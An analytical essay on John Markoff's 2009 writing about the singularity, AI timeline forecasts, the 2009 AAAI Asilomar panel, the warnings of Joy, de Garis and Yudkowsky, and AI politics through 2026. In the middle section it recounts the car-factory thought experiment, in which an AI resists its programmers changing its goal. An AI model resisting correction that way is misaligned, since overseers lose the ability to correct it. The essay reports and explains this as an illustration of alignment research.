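The same data qualify Markoff's historical argument. All six predictions made before 1980 put AI less than the median of 30 years away. If each had an even chance of doing so, the probability that all six would is (1/2)^6, or 1.6%. McCarthy's generation seems to have been unusually optimistic, which makes its failures a poor guide to how wrong later forecasters would be. But Armstrong and Sotala found that the 15 predictions that had already failed were similar to the rest in how far ahead they placed AI.

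They also give a reason for doubt that I find missing from Markoff's essay and more persuasive than anything about religion.

People learn to judge well when they quickly find out whether they were right, but someone who forecasts the arrival of human-level AI may wait decades to find out. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish progress that takes hard work, which managers can schedule reasonably well, from progress that needs a new idea, which nobody can schedule. Anyone who bases a forecast on chip speeds assumes that hard work is enough, and has to show that no new ideas are needed.

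### Markoff's view in 2015 and 2016

Markoff became more doubtful as AI improved. In *The Next Wave* (Markoff, 2015), a talk published by the website Edge, he responded to recent warnings about self-aware machines from Bill Gates, Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking by saying, "I simply don't see it." His main reason was that the price of a transistor had stopped falling in the previous two years. He acknowledged that the pause might not last, but thought it undermined much of what Silicon Valley believed about the future.

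Markoff had also just watched a robotics contest run by the Pentagon's research agency. Three of the 25 teams completed all eight tasks, which included driving a vehicle, opening a door and climbing stairs. The winner took about 45 minutes to do work that he thought a person could do in five. Most of the robots failed at the door. This was fair evidence about robots in 2015, but it came from a single contest, whereas Saffo had looked at the change between two races a year apart.

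Markoff accepted that machines had made dramatic advances in recognising objects and speech, but said they lacked cognition: "We haven't made any breakthroughs in planning and thinking."

Markoff's April 2016 article came a month after AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. In 2009 he had written that his generation would "perhaps" miss the singularity. In the 2016 article he wrote that readers would not be obsolete "for a long time, if ever", and attributed this view to most researchers. He gave three reasons. Biologists did not fully understand intelligence, so there was no good model of it for computers to simulate. AI had a long history of exaggerated promises. And Moore's Law seemed about to stall, which he called further evidence that there would be "no quick path to thinking machines".

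The first reason assumes that engineers must understand the brain before they can build a thinking machine. Kurzweil made much the same assumption when he expected brain scans to supply the software. Biologists still lack a full account of intelligence, but developers got a long way by training networks on text instead. The second reason is weak because, as already described, a broken promise is little evidence of the true date. The third was partly right about chip costs but wrong about the consequence, because companies bought more chips and found better methods.

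### What AI could do by late 2026

The remark about planning and thinking is now the most outdated. Developers now train reasoning models to work through a problem at length before answering, and build agents that carry out tasks with many steps. Ho and colleagues noted in 2025 that the length of task AI systems could complete was doubling every few months, and a system that could not plan at all would not complete the longer tasks.

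The essay's definition of the singularity requires superhuman intelligence, self-awareness, machines that design better machines, and a vast acceleration in technology as a result, so planning alone would not meet it. AI is now superhuman at some tasks. AlphaGo could only play Go, while today's models can write code, solve science problems and hold a conversation, but that range does not make them better than people at all of these tasks.

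AI systems that write code now help build their successors, which people in 2009 could reasonably have dismissed as science fiction. But people still set the goals, and Kurzweil's version, in which machines take over invention, has not happened. Doing this work well also doesn't show that a machine is self-aware.

The acceleration is the hardest part to judge. Scores on tests of AI are weak evidence about technology in general. Epoch AI found that those scores rose faster from 2024. A Singularitarian would expect such a rise early in an intelligence explosion, but Saffo would also expect it on the steep part of an S-curve, and the two curves look much alike until one of them starts to level off.

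## Warnings and expert judgement, from the essay to the Asilomar panel

Markoff quotes three people who thought advanced technology could end in disaster: William Joy, Hugo de Garis and Eliezer Yudkowsky. He answers all three by saying that the singularity is probably a long way off. That is a fair reply to Yudkowsky, but the disaster Joy described could happen without a superhuman machine, and the war de Garis described could start before anyone had built one.

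### What the three warnings claimed

Joy had written much of the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system, so the Valley could hardly call him a technophobe. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) traced his unease to a hotel bar in 1998, where Kurzweil told him that people were going to become robots or fuse with them. His main argument is that the products of genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) might copy themselves, so they could keep spreading after a single accident or attack, unlike a bomb, which goes off once. Nuclear weapons also require rare materials and closely guarded information, whereas a small group could use the newer technologies with "knowledge alone". Joy called the danger "knowledge-enabled mass destruction".

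His remedy was "relinquishment", giving up the most dangerous technologies and even the pursuit of some kinds of knowledge. He cited the United States as a precedent because it abandoned biological weapons unilaterally before the 1972 treaty. He admitted that inspection would be harder this time because companies were developing the new technologies for sale.

In 2009 Joy told Markoff, "I wasn't saying we would be supplanted by something." But in his 2000 essay he had written that he might be making tools for "the technology that may replace our species", and that an intelligent robot seemed possible by 2030. His warning about misuse is still the stronger half of his case, since it does not depend on a forecast of superhuman machines. It fits AI imperfectly, though, because training the leading models takes buildings full of expensive chips, which governments can find much more easily than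 a basement laboratory. The warning applies better after training, because anyone can copy a model once its developer has published it.

De Garis had been making his forecast for twenty years. In *What If AI Succeeds?* (1989), he predicted that the question of which species should be dominant would probably rule global politics in the twenty-first century, and he asked for a world conference on it. By 2008, in *The Artilect War*, he had named three sides in the conflict over "artilects", artificial intellects vastly more capable than people. Cosmists want to build them, Terrans want to prevent it, and Cyborgs want to become artilects by adding to their own brains.

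De Garis expects a war because the Terrans could not defeat artilects once they existed and would have to kill the Cosmists before then. The Cosmists would foresee this and arm themselves. The argument is coherent, and it depends only on enough people believing that artilects are coming soon.

De Garis's estimate of billions of deaths is much weaker. He extended a graph that runs from about 1 million dead in the Napoleonic wars to 20 million in the First World War and 50 to 100 million in the Second. Three wars are too few to support a forecast for the late twenty-first century, and the graph leaves out the decades since 1945, when no war came close to the last figure. He also asked his lecture audiences to vote on whether to build artilects, and they usually split between 40/60 and 60/40. He expected an even split to make the conflict more bitter. But he noticed that most people, himself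 included, were torn, and people who are torn seem unlikely to exterminate either side.

Markoff's summary is least accurate about Yudkowsky's proposal. *The Coming Superbrain* describes friendly AI as a discipline for keeping machines "our servants or equals rather than our masters". That description concerns rank, whereas Yudkowsky was writing about what a machine does and why. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) defined Friendly AI as "the production of human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" in systems advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. He assumed that such a system might soon be far more intelligent than people and that nobody could rely on force to restrain it. It would then be neither a servant nor an equal in any ordinary sense. The Singularity Institute's introduction, *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), describes the question as "not one of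 dominance or even coexistence but rather creation".

The introduction illustrates the problem with an AI in a car factory whose one absolute goal is to paint cars green. When the factory decides that it wants red cars, the AI predicts that it will paint fewer cars green if the programmers change its goal. That is a bad result by its current goal, so it resists the change, though it feels no resentment and has no wish to rule anyone. The example explains why intelligent machines might be dangerous much better than Skynet does. The proposed solution was to build an AI that treats its goals as uncertain beliefs about what its programmers intended, so that it would take a correction as useful information.

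In 2001, Yudkowsky was optimistic about how much work this would take. He expected that even in a hurried project, making the AI friendly would take at most a tenth as many programming hours as the rest of the AI. He also rejected Joy's relinquishment as "implausible to the point of impossibility", because faster computers would eventually put AI within reach of any country or group that refused to comply. He has since become far more pessimistic and campaigns for an international ban on superintelligence. The post *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) marks a year since he and Nate Soares published a book of the same name on why superhuman AI "would kill us all".

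### The Asilomar panel

Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher, commissioned a study of such fears in 2008 as president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). He chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including the two chairs. They included the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng, the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, and Sebastian Thrun, whose team had won the 2005 desert race that impressed Saffo. A blog post, *Imagining the Singularity in 1965* (2009), reproduces the panel's instructions, which were to consider machines that might "surpass human intelligence in a variety of ways" and to respond to concerns about losing control of them.

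The members worked in three subgroups, one on the pace of AI and the fear of losing control, one on shorter-term problems, and one on ethics and law. After several months of email and telephone calls, they met privately at Asilomar in late February 2009. AAAI's page shows 19 people there and dates the meeting to 21 and 22 February. Markoff later gave the date as 25 February, but the organisers' date is probably more reliable.

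Molecular biologists had met at Asilomar in 1975 to discuss the risks of altering genes, after halting some of their experiments. In their interim report of August 2009, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) welcomed the association with that meeting but warned against taking it too far. The biologists had faced a sudden new power, whereas AI researchers openly called their own progress somewhat disappointing.

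The chairs recorded "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and any large-scale loss of control. The subgroup recommended telling the public that radical outcomes were unlikely and explaining "the overall comfort of scientists in this realm". But the members saw value in more research on how to understand and verify what complex computer systems might do. Some wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion".

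The other two subgroups were more worried, and their work has aged better. The subgroup on short-term problems asked for machines that could explain their reasoning and uncertainties. It also warned of malicious software that might study a person for a long time and then act in secret, though the chairs knew of no such case yet. The ethics and law subgroup discussed who would be liable when a self-directing system did unexpected harm. It also considered machines that appear to care about people without feeling anything, long before chatbot companions became common.

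The judgement of a panel like this is good evidence about the near future. If any laboratory in 2009 had been close to a machine that could redesign itself, these 25 people would probably have known, so their doubts were a sound reason not to expect one within a few years. They had much less evidence about 2030 or 2040, because a researcher can know the current methods well without knowing which methods will replace them. The members had also been talking to one another for months, so their agreement is weaker evidence than 25 separate judgements would be.

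Horvitz was not neutral on the subject either. He told Markoff that technologists were "replacing religion" and that their ideas resembled the Rapture. He also thought AAAI would eventually have to respond to people alarmed by intelligent machines. He commissioned the study partly to answer a public worry he found exaggerated, though that doesn't make the panel's conclusion wrong.

The more serious problem is that the chairs gave very little of the reasoning. They wanted scientists to share the rationale for their comfort, but did not explain it themselves. They gave no probability, did not say how many agreed, and set no date, without which nobody can show that "low likelihood" was mistaken. They wrote that technical work would probably improve understanding of how likely an intelligence explosion was, yet in the next paragraph they reported the advice to tell the public that it was unlikely.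 A summary of a few pages cannot include every argument, but no final report seems to have followed.

### Markoff's article on the panel

In July 2009, before the chairs had published anything, Markoff reported on the meeting in The New York Times article *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man*. The headline is close to the opposite of what the panel concluded about superintelligence. Markoff supports the headline in his first paragraphs, where he describes the researchers as "impressed and alarmed" and says they were debating limits on research.

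The rest of the article is more accurate. Markoff lists mostly near-term worries: robots that can kill without a human decision, the loss of jobs, and criminals who use synthetic speech to pass as human. He reports that the researchers thought they were a long way from HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. They also generally discounted the idea that intelligence "might spring spontaneously from the Internet", which is how Markoff had opened his May essay. As in May, he does not give their reasons.

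Markoff writes that the meeting changed the thinking of Tom Mitchell, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, who had arrived believing that Joy and Kurzweil were "far off in their predictions". Mitchell says he now wants to be more outspoken, particularly about the vast amounts of data that companies and others collect on people's lives, but he does not go on to agree with either Joy or Kurzweil.

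Markoff could not easily have mentioned the Asilomar meeting in his May essay, because panel members first discussed it with outsiders in July. His July article credits I. J. Good with the idea of an intelligence explosion, which the essay did not. The blogger who preserved the panel's instructions had guessed that Markoff found Good on Wikipedia, but Markoff replied that he had learned of Good from Horvitz.

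### Dissent and second thoughts

At least one Asilomar panelist, David McAllester, disagreed with the sceptics. He told the computer scientist Lance Fortnow that the singularity could come within a couple of decades and would certainly come eventually, though he would not commit to a date. Fortnow (2009) reported this in *The Singularity*, a post on the blog Computational Complexity, where he also complained that Markoff's article read "a bit like a bad science fiction story".

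McAllester expected two milestones. At the first, people would be able to converse easily with computers, which they would notice when automated help systems became genuinely helpful. At the second, a computer would make a better version of itself, which would do the same again. Computers have since reached the first, well within the couple of decades he predicted. The second is Good's intelligence explosion. The panel was "overall" sceptical about it, though evidently at least one member thought it was bound to happen. Fortnow disagreed with McAllester because he believed that no machine could achieve human self-awareness and reasoning.

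In the slides for a talk about five years after the study, *Intelligence Explosion* (Selman), co-chair Selman recalled that the panel had seen no great urgency and had found the warnings from outside the field too alarmist. He wrote that "a good fraction of AI researchers" had since changed their minds, mainly because machines were finally starting to see and hear. Earlier researchers had developed methods for planning and reasoning on the assumption that something else would supply the perception, which was now possible.

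The improvement came largely from neural networks. Selman noted that the core ideas dated from the mid-1980s but had needed several orders of magnitude more computing power and data. He said researchers had not predicted the advance and many had abandoned neural networks. This is the best evidence of what the 2009 panel could not foresee. Selman still doubted whether machines could manage common sense. His example was a sentence in which a large ball crashes through a table "because it was made of Styrofoam", and the reader has to work out whether "it" is the ball or the table. Current language models do this easily.

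In *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz (2014) explained that many of the panel's questions were too large for a single meeting, so he had persuaded Stanford University to host a programme that would report every five years for a century. His list of topics included loss of control. He asked whether such outcomes were possible and what research would help to prevent them, a more open position than the panel's advice to reassure people.

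The programme's first report, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, 2016), was less open. Five of its seventeen authors, including the chair, Peter Stone, had served on the 2009 panel. The report found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind" and judged that a race of superhuman robots was probably not even possible. Unlike the 2009 chairs, it gave some of its reasons, which were that no general-purpose AI existed and that each application typically took years of specialised research. Both points were accurate in 2016, but developers now use one trained model for a great many tasks, so neither supports the conclusion any longer.

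### Surveys and an open letter

Days after the Asilomar meeting, another group of researchers gave much nearer dates. They met in Virginia in March 2009 for AGI-09, the second conference on artificial general intelligence. According to IEET's *Debate on AGI* (2009), de Garis was there to debate J. Storrs Hall of the Foresight Institute, a group that promotes nanotechnology, and Hall expected intelligent machines to create a utopia. Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel surveyed 21 attendees and published the results in 2011 as *How Long Until Human-Level AI?* The median respondent gave a 10% chance that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2020, a 50% chance by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075.

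Most people who travel to a conference on general intelligence think it is achievable, so these 21 were no more representative of AI research than Horvitz's panel. But they gave numbers and dates, so their answers can be checked. Language models already pass short versions of the Turing test, well before 2040. The survey also shows how much Markoff's reassurance depended on whom he asked. He would be about 90 in 2040, so the median respondent gave his generation a modest chance of seeing human-level AI, though passing the Turing test is far short of the singularity.

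Experts in 2026 still give fairly distant dates for a demanding enough milestone. In April and May the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when AI would beat professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Its June report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), gives a median of 2050 for the experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests. Both medians are conditional on the milestone being reached this century, so they exclude the possibility that it comes later or never. They do not show that experts have become more cautious since AGI-09, because beating almost every professional in every such job is far harder than passing for human in conversation.

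The clearest change is in what people inside the industry ask governments to do. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The 2009 panel had wanted researchers to calm the public about machines that build better machines, whereas these employees wanted governments to be able to slow that process. The signatories chose themselves, so the letter doesn't show what share of their colleagues agree. It is also consistent with the survey, since someone who expects the milestone in 2050 might still want the tools ready early.

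### De Garis's political forecast

De Garis told Markoff that whether to build artificial intellects would become "the dominant political question of the century". By 2026 it was at least a political question. In September lawmakers unveiled a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level department to police the AI industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). On the same day, Time published *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026), which urges governments to act without waiting for "another warning shot". That week, world leaders at the United Nations also called for restraint. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, welcomed their calls in *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026) but asked for practical measures.

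Critics of the bill raised a problem that de Garis had not foreseen. Del Schlangen argued in Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits they want to ban. De Garis's Terrans and Cosmists fight over machines trillions of times more capable than people, which would be easy to recognize. Lawmakers have to decide which products to ban when each is only slightly better than the last, and people who agree that superintelligence is dangerous may still disagree about which products qualify.

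In November, Axios reported in *AI Leaders Clash Over Surrendering Human Free Will* (2026) that some employees of Anthropic think humanity will hand decisions to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Alexandr Wang of Meta argued for keeping people in charge, without naming Anthropic. Anthropic replied that it trains its models not to undermine human oversight. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will, according to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO Warns Against Handing Human Control Over to AI* (2026). He distinguished between AI that governs society and AI that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

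All of these companies build advanced AI, so de Garis would presumably have counted their leaders as Cosmists. He treated building the machines and giving way to them as a single choice, but these leaders want to build them and publicly insist that people should stay in control. The view closest to Cosmism is the one Axios attributed to some Anthropic employees, and even that concerns who makes decisions, with no suggestion that artilects should replace humanity. De Garis was right that the subject would reach national politics, which it did early in the century. It does not yet dominate national politics, and he expected the war late in the century.
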